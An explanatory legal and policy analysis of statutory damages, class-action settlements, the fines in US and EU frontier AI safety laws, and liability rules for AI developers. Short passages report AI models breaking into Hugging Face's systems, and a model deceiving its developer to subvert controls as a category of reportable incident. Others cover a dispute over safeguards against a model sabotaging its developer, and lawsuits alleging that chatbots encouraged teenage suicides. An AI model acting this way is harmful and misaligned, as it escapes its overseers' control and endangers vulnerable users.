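| Meta, sued by Texas | $25 billion per million Texans, at the maximum of $25,000 each | $1.4 billion over five years | System already closed before the state sued |
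| Anthropic, *Bartz* class action | $362 million to $72 billion, at $750 to $150,000 per book | $1.5 billion | Destruction of pirated copies |

Facebook offers the best evidence of a change in conduct. Users sued in 2015 over a feature that recognized faces in photos and suggested names for them. The company first agreed to pay $550 million, but the judge doubted that this was enough, and he approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. Later that year Facebook announced that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion face templates. The lawsuit was only one source of pressure, since the company had also reached a $5 billion privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. But when the company, now called Meta, began testing face recognition again in 2024 to catch scam advertisements, it initially left out Illinois and Texas, apparently because of those states'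 laws.

Texas sued Meta in 2022, a few months after the company announced the closure. The $1.4 billion Meta paid in 2024 therefore cannot have caused the closure, though fear of such a lawsuit may have contributed. The case also shows that a company can face a very large per-violation claim without a class action, because only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law.

Clearview AI sells a face search engine built from billions of photographs that it copied from the internet. It could not afford anything close to the statutory damages, so in 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the photographs a share of the company. Attorneys general from 22 states had objected, partly because the deal didn't restrict what Clearview could do. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had barred it from selling access to its database to most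 private companies. The equity deal creates an uncomfortable incentive because the victims now collect more if Clearview grows.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. US copyright law normally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, with up to $150,000 for willful infringement and as little as $200 for innocent infringement. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books could be lawful but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He then certified a class action. *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in 'business-ending' damages* (Nolan, 2025) described the stakes for the company, and the parties settled that August.

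The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment per work is about 2 percent of the theoretical maximum and far more than the price of a book, though a lost sale may be the wrong comparison. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 each, half of the total fee, to license a book for AI training for three years. By that measure, $3,000 is in the range of what a willing buyer might have paid, but Anthropic's payment doesn't license any future use.

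The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated copies. It releases the company only from claims over past conduct, and authors can still sue over what its models produce. Objectors asked for a licensing scheme and the deletion of AI models, but the court found that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had already made a larger change in 2024, before the authors sued, when it began buying and scanning printed books, so the settlement didn't cause that change.

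The court granted the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that two groups of lawyers appealed over fees and a class member appealed the settlement itself. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own lawsuits. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, would probably go out in the week of November 23, 2026.

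### Why large claims settle

A class action lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first certify the class, which means accepting that the claims are similar enough to decide together. If each claim is worth a fixed sum, certification multiplies that sum by the size of the class.

Suppose an AI company collected voice recordings from 2 million people without the required consent notice. Each person's loss is worth $10, so the total harm is $20 million, but a statute awards $1,000 per person. The company's lawyers think it has a 90 percent chance of winning a class-action trial. The remaining 10 percent chance of owing $2 billion is an expected liability of $200 million, ten times the harm. If the company is worth $1.5 billion, losing would also bankrupt it. Its managers might well pay $250 million to avoid that risk, and the plaintiffs might well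 accept, since they would probably get nothing at trial.

If all 2 million people sued separately, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of winning, the average bill would still be $200 million. But the actual total would be close to that average, so the company would face almost no risk of ruin. Class certification therefore makes the outcome riskier even when it leaves the average unchanged. In practice it also raises the average, because hardly anyone would sue alone over $10 or even $1,000.

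*In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995) concerned blood products contaminated with HIV. Manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 trials. Class certification would have let a single jury decide an issue affecting thousands of claims, with perhaps $25 billion at stake. In an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, the court refused to allow it, partly because the companies might settle rather than risk their survival on one jury's verdict.

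Companies may settle even after a verdict. In 2022, the first BIPA class action to reach a jury led to a $228 million award against the railway company BNSF, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 truck drivers. The judge later threw out the award because the damages were discretionary and a jury should set them. BNSF then settled for $75 million.

Settling doesn't remove the incentive to take care. If a consent notice costs $1 million and would save the company in the example a $250 million settlement, the company will write the notice. This incentive works only if careful companies pay clearly less than careless ones and companies know beforehand what the law requires. BIPA meets both conditions fairly well because written consent is cheap and the statute describes it. Nobody has written down what reasonable care means for testing a frontier AI model. A settlement in such a case would end the lawsuit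 before a court could decide, so the next developer would know what a lawsuit costs but not how to avoid one. *Bartz* is a milder example. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal closed the case without setting a precedent.

### Are these settlements coerced?

Judge Henry Friendly described the results of class actions as "blackmail settlements" in 1973, and the US Supreme Court repeated a version of the concern in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). On this view, a company that has probably done nothing wrong must settle because it can't afford even a small chance of losing. Settlements then depend more on the company's fear of losing than on its conduct, so it gains little from being careful.

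Charles Silver disputes this in *"We're Scared to Death"* (2003). He argues that a defendant that settles for roughly the amount it expects to lose has paid what the claims are worth, and that a large payment may simply reflect a large number of valid claims. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned similarly in *Murray v. GMAC Mortgage* (2006) that if legislators set damages per person and a company wrongs many people, a court should not refuse to certify the class just because the total is high. A judge can reduce an excessive award after the verdict.

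The two sides disagree mainly about how weak the underlying claims are. *Bartz* fits Silver's account better than Friendly's. The plaintiffs had already won the ruling that mattered most, and the court called their downloading claim strong, though not certain to succeed. Anthropic's request to appeal the class certification was still pending, so the risk of ruin probably raised the settlement somewhat. Facebook had lost its own appeal against certification before it settled, yet it paid less than a tenth of what the class would have received at $1,000 each, which is remarkably little if fear of ruin drove the settlement.

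But incentives depend on more than the pressure to settle. In the voice-recording example, the company pays more than ten times the harm whether we call the settlement coerced or fair. The settlement's strength as a deterrent comes from the $1,000 that legislators chose and the 2 million people affected by one missing notice.

### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits statutory damages. The leading case is *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), in which a railway had overcharged two sisters by 66 cents each. Arkansas law allowed a penalty of $50 to $300 per passenger, and each sister won $75, more than a hundred times her loss. The Supreme Court upheld the awards and held that a penalty is unconstitutional only if it is "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense" and obviously unreasonable. The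 Court added that a state may base the penalty on the public wrong as well as the private loss.

*Williams* didn't decide whether damages that are acceptable for one violation remain acceptable when multiplied by a million. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a company selling weight-loss products had made about 1.85 million illegal automated calls. At the statutory minimum of $500 per call, the company owed $925 million. The federal appeals court for the western states held that such a total can violate due process even if $500 for one call does not. It told the trial judge to reconsider the award, considering factors such as the company's fault, the total sum and whether the violations were merely technical. The appeals court expected awards to fail this test only in extreme cases.

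These limits give a defendant little reassurance before trial, because they help only if it loses and a judge then reduces the damages by an amount it can't predict. They also worry plaintiffs. The *Bartz* court cited a possible due process challenge as a reason for authors to accept $3,000 rather than seek a larger verdict at trial. Uncertainty about the cap therefore pushes both sides toward settlement.

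Damages for a catastrophe would probably never reach the cap, because a fixed sum per victim covers so little of the harm when people die. Courts would be most likely to cut awards where a company slightly harmed millions of people, which is also where fixed sums produce the largest totals.

### The case for fixed sums

Statutory damages shouldn't be judged only by the largest bills. A worker whose employer stores her fingerprint carelessly has lost something, since she can't replace a finger as she could a password. Without statutory damages, she would have to prove a dollar value for that loss, which would be difficult. Even if she could prove a loss of $50, no lawyer would take the case for a share of that. In Shavell's model, the probability that victims sue would be close to zero, and so would the employer's expected liability.

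A fixed sum solves both problems, because the worker needn't prove the amount and a lawyer can afford to represent her. It may also be less excessive than it looks. If each worker loses $50 and only one offending employer in twenty is ever sued, $1,000 per worker makes the average offender's expected liability equal to the harm. This is the same arithmetic as dividing a fine by the chance of detection. But it works only if offenders are sued more or less at random. Lawyers prefer defendants with many customers and plenty of money, so a large company may be almost sure to be sued while a small one escapes.

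California applied this approach to AI with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that simulate friends or partners. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is a machine and that they should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

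The law is narrower than BIPA because the plaintiff must have suffered an injury, but it is still unclear how to count violations. If a teenager talks to a chatbot for six hours a day over 100 days and it never gives a reminder, the operator might owe $1,000 for a single failure or $200,000 for 200 missed reminders. New York's own companion law avoids some of this difficulty by setting civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day.

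California's choice between actual damages and a fixed minimum is sensible. When a family can show that a missing safeguard contributed to a death, their actual damages will far exceed $1,000, and the operator's liability grows with the harm. When the injury is real but small or hard to value, the minimum keeps the claim viable. BIPA has the same structure, but its fixed sums have attracted nearly all the attention because plaintiffs can rarely prove larger losses. A similar rule for frontier AI would leave catastrophes to harm-based liability and reserve the fixed sum for minor incidents that might otherwise go unpunished.

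### Evidence about conduct

There is little systematic evidence on whether per-violation damages make companies safer. The clearest reaction to BIPA has been for companies to withhold products from Illinois. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because the toy recognizes faces, and in 2018 Google blocked Illinois users from a popular feature that matched their selfies with paintings. Both companies limited their activity in the state rather than taking more care. This reduces the risk to people in Illinois, but it also denies the products to those who would happily have consented. If a general AI model caused a catastrophe, its developer could not so easily confine the harm to states with weaker laws.

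Statutory damages have also had some effect on individuals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, followed more than 2,000 people who shared music files while the US recording industry threatened and then sued file sharers. Most of the heaviest sharers offered fewer files, but plenty of music remained available. Fixed damages work less well against offenders whom nobody can identify. Damages of $500 per illegal call nearly ruined ViSalus, but Americans still receive tens of billions of automated calls a year because many of the callers are scammers who hide where they are.

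A fixed charge can encourage the conduct it is supposed to prevent. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to wait when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. Late arrivals at the six centers roughly doubled over the next few weeks and stayed at that level after the centers dropped the fine.

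One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Another is that they had not known how the center might react to lateness, and they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was trivial. The second seems especially relevant to companies. A developer unsure how regulators would treat a missing safeguard might be cautious, and a published schedule of small penalties could reassure it.

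The experiment can't support much more than that, because it covered ten centers in one city, the fine was very small, and the parents knew the teachers personally. Gneezy and Rustichini did not dispute that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Companies also differ from parents because many of them already treat fines as a cost of business, so a fine has less guilt to displace. Their engineers may still take a rule more seriously if they think breaking it is wrong and not just expensive.

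In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), Robert Cooter distinguished between charging people for an activity (a price) and forbidding it (a sanction). A price suits conduct that is worth allowing when its benefit exceeds its harm, but officials must be able to measure that harm well. If they want to stop the conduct with a sanction, they need to know which conduct to forbid. Per-violation damages can work as either, depending on their size. A chatbot company that pays $1,000 for a missed reminder may add the expense to its budget. It can't so easily budget for violating an injunction like the one OpenAI's critics are seeking, because knowingly disobeying a court order is contempt, and the judge can keep raising the penalty until the company complies.

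## Are the fixed fines in AI safety laws large enough to matter?

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the United States according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer that breaks it owes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which take in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

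A fine deters a developer if the expected penalty exceeds what the developer saves by breaking the rule. Some of these rules cost very little to obey, so even a fine that looks trivial in this comparison may deter violations. A million dollars may be enough to make a company post a document on its website, but far too little to make it postpone a release.

### What each law would charge

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. New York adopted a similar design in its RAISE Act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The act's penalty clause, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), allows larger fines for repeat violations.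 Developers that fail to file certain disclosures with the state also owe $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, so the maximum fine rises with the company's size. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, which makes this an act-based sanction that requires fault.

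SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have fined developers up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

None of the federal proposals of 2026 had become law by December. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments (Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session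 opens in January 2027 will lapse.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act in March. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The three senators had not published any text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks.

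The AI developer Anthropic also set out its preferred rules in June, in the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), and circulated a draft bill in Congress in October. A company spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The table uses the framework.

| Law or proposal | Size of the fine | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
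|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Missing document, false statement, unreported incident, or breach of the developer's own safety framework | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same four failures | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breach of the duties for general-purpose models; refusing information, access or a measure the Commission requests | Commission able to fine since August 2, 2026 |
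| California SB 1047 | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | Breach of a safety duty that causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | Breach of duties on safety frameworks, reports, incidents or audits | Discussion draft; FRONTIER Act introduced in its place |
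| Trump America AI Act draft | At least $1 million a day | Not taking part in federal evaluations | Discussion draft |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Unknown | Unknown | Under negotiation in September, no public text |
| Anthropic's framework | Rises with repeat violations and global revenue; no figures | Missing evaluation, safety framework or incident report | Company proposal |

### How a developer can comply and still be unsafe

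Most of the violations that trigger these fines are failures to provide accurate information. In California and New York, a developer can owe a fine for a missing document, a false statement or an unreported incident, no matter how safe its models are. The only violation that concerns how a developer runs its systems is a breach of its safety framework, which the developer writes itself.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it protects the model from theft. But the law sets no maximum level of risk. The developer in the earlier example, which could choose among four safety regimes, could write a framework that promises only the basic regime, follow it, publish its estimate of a 1 percent chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, and release the model. It would owe no fine,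 even though the expected harm would be $2 billion.

Penalizing developers for breaching their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a demanding precaution can owe a penalty for falling short, while a breach is hard to prove against a competitor that commits to nothing specific. A developer can also weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

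SB 53's ban on false statements doesn't close this gap. A developer isn't penalized for a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The law therefore requires something like reasonable care in describing dangers, but it doesn't require developers to take the same care to avoid creating them.

Incident reporting is weakest for near misses. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the known damage was to data and computers. Unless such an event causes a catastrophe, it is reportable only if the model used deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed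 to provoke it doesn't count. Lawyers could argue about whether the July incident qualifies. The draft Great American AI Act doesn't require actual harm, but it leaves out the deception category, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Lawmakers have twice tried to penalize dangerous releases directly. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when Hochul first signed it in December 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final penalty clause does not cover such releases, and its maximums are a tenth as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53's maximum penalty also fell from $10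 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, losing the ban on dangerous releases probably matters more than the smaller fines, although public discussion often concerns the fines.

SB 1047's compute-based fine applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In that respect it resembled harm-based liability, but the amount didn't grow with the damage. A developer whose model cost $1 billion to train would have been fined at most $100 million for a first violation, whether the model killed one person or a thousand. The bill also allowed the state to sue for damages, which could have added to what the developer owed.

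Of the laws in force, the EU's goes furthest. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so disclosing a danger without mitigating it does not satisfy the law. The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market, and can fine one that refuses. But these duties are broad, and a provider can argue that its mitigation was adequate.

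In the United States, Blackburn's proposed daily fine would penalize a developer for skipping a federal evaluation, not for doing badly in it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a licensed outside auditor every six months to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that referral to the attorneys general would be mandatory where a catastrophic risk is imminent. Anthropic recommends fines for missing evaluations, frameworks and incident reports under any system. It lists fines for deploying a model with inadequately mitigated risks only as one option legislators might choose.

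### The fines beside revenue and the cost of delay

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million in little more than a minute. Three percent of that revenue is about $12 billion.

Comparing a fine with revenue only shows whether a company would notice it. The fine also has to be compared with what a frontier developer gains by breaking the rule, which is often time. Suppose a new model would raise the $50 billion company's revenue by 10 percent, and half of the increase would be profit. Each day of delay then costs the company about $7 million, so a $1 million fine is equivalent to about three and a half hours of delay. A safety evaluation that holds up the release for 30 days costs about $205 million in lost profit, close to the price of the comprehensive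 regime in the earlier example.

The next table compares this developer with one with revenue of $500 million, which would lose about $2 million from the same delay. In this example, training cost the smaller company $200 million and the larger one $2 billion. Each developer releases its model immediately, without the required evaluation, and completes the evaluation 30 days later.

| Type of fine | Maximum for the smaller developer, which saves $2 million | Maximum for the larger developer, which saves $205 million |
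|---|---|---|
| Flat $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 million a day | $30 million | $30 million |
| 10 percent of training compute | $20 million | $200 million |
| 3 percent of turnover, at least €15 million | €15 million | $1.5 billion |

A flat $1 million fine deters neither developer, even if detection is certain. The daily fine deters the smaller developer if it expects at least a 7 percent chance of paying the full amount, but the larger one would rather pay $30 million than wait. Only the turnover-based fine exceeds the savings of both, and to be deterred by it, the larger developer would have to expect about a one-in-seven chance of paying the maximum. The compute-based fine comes close to the larger developer's savings, but SB 1047 would have imposed it only if the violation also led to harm or an imminent threat.

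These are maximums, and regulators rarely impose them. In July 2026 the EU fined Google $1 billion for breaking antitrust rules, about a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's revenue, although the law allows fines of up to 10 percent. If the Commission fined AI developers at the same fraction of the maximum, the $50 billion developer would owe less than $40 million. For AI models, Article 101 also directs the Commission to consider proportionality and the commitments a provider made in a code of practice.

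The fines look much larger when compared with the cost of paperwork. If preparing a transparency report costs a developer $200,000, a $1 million fine makes publication worthwhile whenever the chance of paying it exceeds 20 percent. Anyone can check online whether a required report is missing, so the actual chance may be close to 100 percent. A $1 million cap can therefore be large enough to get developers to publish the documents at the center of SB 53.

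The fine is a much weaker deterrent to concealment. A developer that reports a serious incident may face lawsuits and lose customers, while one that hides it risks a fine of at most $1 million for failing to report, and only if it is caught. SB 53's best safeguard against concealment is its protection for whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These provisions could discourage concealment more than a larger fine would, because they raise the chance of detection.

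### Flat, daily, escalating and turnover-based fines

A flat cap deters companies less as they grow. Under SB 53, a developer whose revenue rises from $500 million to $50 billion still faces a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, although its profit from an early release may have grown a hundredfold. Courts must consider severity, but the cap limits how much more they can fine a company for a grave violation than for a minor one. A company that hides the theft of a dangerous model owes at most $1 million per violation.

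A daily fine gives a developer a reason to correct a violation quickly. It works well for a missing report or a skipped evaluation, which the developer can still supply, but poorly for acts that can't be undone. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download, the harm may begin on the first day, and the developer can't recall the copies. Daily fines can also become a fee for continuing the violation. The $50 billion developer earns about $7 million a day from its new model, so it can easily pay $1 million a day to keep selling it. Blackburn's draft sets $1 million as a minimum, which would leave room for a larger fine.

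The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal draft's daily penalty may be less stringent than the state laws, because those laws don't clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. Under those laws, an official might count several violations on the same day. The comparison depends on how violations are counted, which was also the problem in the Illinois courts. If a court treats a safety report that is 90 days late as one violation, SB 53 allows a fine of $1 million, while the federal draft allows $90 million. If a developer breaks ten commitments in one day, California could seek $10 million. Legislators could prevent much of this uncertainty by defining "violation" in the statute.

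New York's RAISE Act targets repeat offenders by raising the maximum fine from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Governor Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois also set a $3 million maximum for repeat violations in its frontier AI bill, SB 315. Escalating fines make sense for late paperwork, where a first lapse may be an honest mistake. They are poorly suited to rare catastrophes, because a developer's first violation may be the one that causes the harm. Under the RAISE Act, a developer could in principle be fined more for a second late document than for a first violation that led to a catastrophe.

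Turnover-based fines rise as a company grows, but with a delay, because the EU uses revenue from the preceding financial year. If a developer's revenue rises from $10 billion to $50 billion in a year, its maximum fine is $300 million, or 0.6 percent of its current revenue. Turnover also includes business unrelated to AI. Alphabet's maximum includes 3 percent of its advertising revenue, so it faces a far larger fine than a specialist company that releases an equally dangerous model. If a company has a powerful model but few customers, its maximum fine is still at least €15 million, though that is a modest sum.

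SB 1047 avoided that problem by basing its fine on the cost of the compute used to train the model instead of on the company. Models that cost more to train are usually more capable, and training cost is easier to measure than danger. But as training methods improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model for less money, which lowers the maximum fine.

Anthropic's proposal would make fines escalate and tie them to revenue. That would correct the main weakness of SB 53's cap, but the proposal doesn't specify a percentage, so nobody can calculate how strongly it would deter developers. At 0.01 percent of revenue, for example, the fine for the developer with $50 billion in revenue would be only $5 million.

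### The case for act-based fines

If a developer skips a required report in March, the attorney general can sue in April for a sum the developer can afford, without waiting for a catastrophe or proving what caused it. By contrast, if a terrorist uses an AI model while making a biological weapon, victims who sue the developer must show that its carelessness contributed to the attack, and the developer may reply that the terrorist could have found the same instructions in a library. New York's penalty clause expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe, but that argument is no defense to a fine for failing to publish a safety framework.

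Disclosure rules also give regulators some of the information they would need to require specific precautions. SB 53 makes large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, information that outsiders would otherwise never see. From January 2027, the office must also publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. In its findings, the legislature presents transparency as a partial measure and states that safety will also depend on developers taking "due care."

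Courts can use some of this information. In a negligence case, a judge can compare the developer's conduct with its published framework, and a broken commitment may help a victim persuade a jury. But California exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from its public records law, so victims can't get them through a records request. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, though they must keep the full versions for five years.

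Companies may care about a violation for reasons other than the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that developers could lose public goodwill, though that depends on somebody discovering the violation and on customers caring about it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million per violation a high ceiling that is likely to encourage compliance. This seems right for a company's lawyers, who usually advise it to obey a clear and inexpensive rule whatever the penalty, but it is less convincing for a decision about whether to postpone a flagship model.

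Regulators can also influence developers without fining them. New York's law creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which has a record of aggressive cybersecurity examinations. According to PYMNTS, developers should expect detailed document reviews and possibly consent orders, which are settlements that require a company to change how it operates. Difficult questions from an examiner every few months might influence a safety team more than an unlikely $3 million fine.

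An injunction is potentially the strongest of these tools. If a court stops the $50 billion developer from releasing its model for 30 days, the company loses about $205 million, roughly 200 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. The Great American AI Act draft would let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions. The RAISE Act's original penalty clause also allowed injunctions (Counsel Stack, *N.Y. General Business § 1422*, 2026), but the final clause provides only for civil penalties. SB 53's penalty clause is also limited to money, although employees can seek injunctions against retaliation.

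Anthropic's October draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or to that of outside evaluators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He also objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock's concern that they would compete to offer cheap and undemanding audits. Anthropic had identified the same danger in its June framework, calling it "evaluator shopping," and had suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign some at random. After the criticism,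 the company's head of federal affairs said it would revise part of the draft and suggested that later proposals would address other concerns.

Some of these restrictions are defensible, because a mistaken order could keep a useful model off the market for months, and officials might use a broad power to punish a company they dislike. But a threat to block a release deters a developer only if the developer believes the government could win in time. A court that must first find that a catastrophe is imminent will seldom act against a developer that has only skipped precautions.

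### Enforcement so far

Of the laws and proposals in the table, only SB 53 and the EU AI Act could have produced a fine by December 2026. By then the European Commission had held its power to fine for four months, and New York's attorney general could not yet use hers.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required additional safeguards against such a model behaving deceptively or sabotaging its developer's work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also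 act independently over long periods. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute concerns the only SB 53 trigger that covers conduct, and it depends on the meaning of a sentence OpenAI wrote. If the attorney general proved a single violation, the company would owe at most $1 million. A ruling on how courts should read an ambiguous framework could matter much more to other developers. If courts resolve ambiguity in the developer's favor, vague commitments become safer than precise ones. Resolving it against the developer would give companies a reason to write clearly, though they could also respond by promising less.

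## What would strict liability change compared with negligence?

Fines under SB 53 and the RAISE Act go to the state, so people injured by a model have to sue the developer to get compensation. In the United States, they could sue under three legal rules, each of which requires them to prove something different.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Does it cover AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the victim a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury | Yes |
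| Product liability | The developer sold or distributed a defective product, and the defect caused the injury | Unsettled, because courts disagree about whether software is a product |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | The activity belongs in this category and caused the injury | Probably not, unless legislators decide that it should |

Product liability is only partly strict, although lawyers often call it strict. A flaw that makes a chatbot harmful would usually count as a design defect, since every copy shares it. Many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which Ramakrishnan considers close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, regardless of how careful the manufacturer was.

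The rule for abnormally dangerous activities is truly strict, but courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. A gun maker, for example, isn't strictly liable when a customer shoots someone. The activity must also be uncommon, and Ramakrishnan expects this to become harder to show as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities.

### Two lawsuits over teenage suicides

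Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and held that the chatbot was a product, at least for claims about the app's design. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the boy's death.

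In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. The complaint, filed in California in August 2025, accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of moving up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day. The family says that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. In its answer that November, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness.

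If the case reaches a jury, the family must show that the testing fell short of reasonable care to win on negligence, although nobody has set a standard for how long such tests should last. They must also connect the short testing period to the death, for example by showing that OpenAI would have found the dangerous behavior in a longer test and fixed it. And they must show that Raine would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently.

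Strict liability would remove the first two hurdles but not the third. The family would not have to prove anything about OpenAI's testing, but OpenAI could still argue that the illness, not the chatbot, caused the death.

Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would demand more proof of causation under strict liability than under negligence, though he admits that this is speculative. Courts sometimes relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case that he cites, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The sailor might have drowned even if the captain had searched, but the court ordered the shipowner to pay full damages. Under strict liability, evidence of such carelessness would no longer be formally relevant.

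The burden of proof affects how much a developer spends on safety. In the earlier example, the comprehensive regime costs $200 million, and the advanced one costs $50 million but leaves $1 billion of expected harm. Suppose that after a catastrophe, victims have a 40 percent chance of proving that the model caused it. Under negligence they must also prove carelessness, and they succeed one time in three. A careless developer therefore pays after only about 13 percent of catastrophes. It chooses the advanced regime because the expected total cost is $183 million, less than the $200 million for the comprehensive one.

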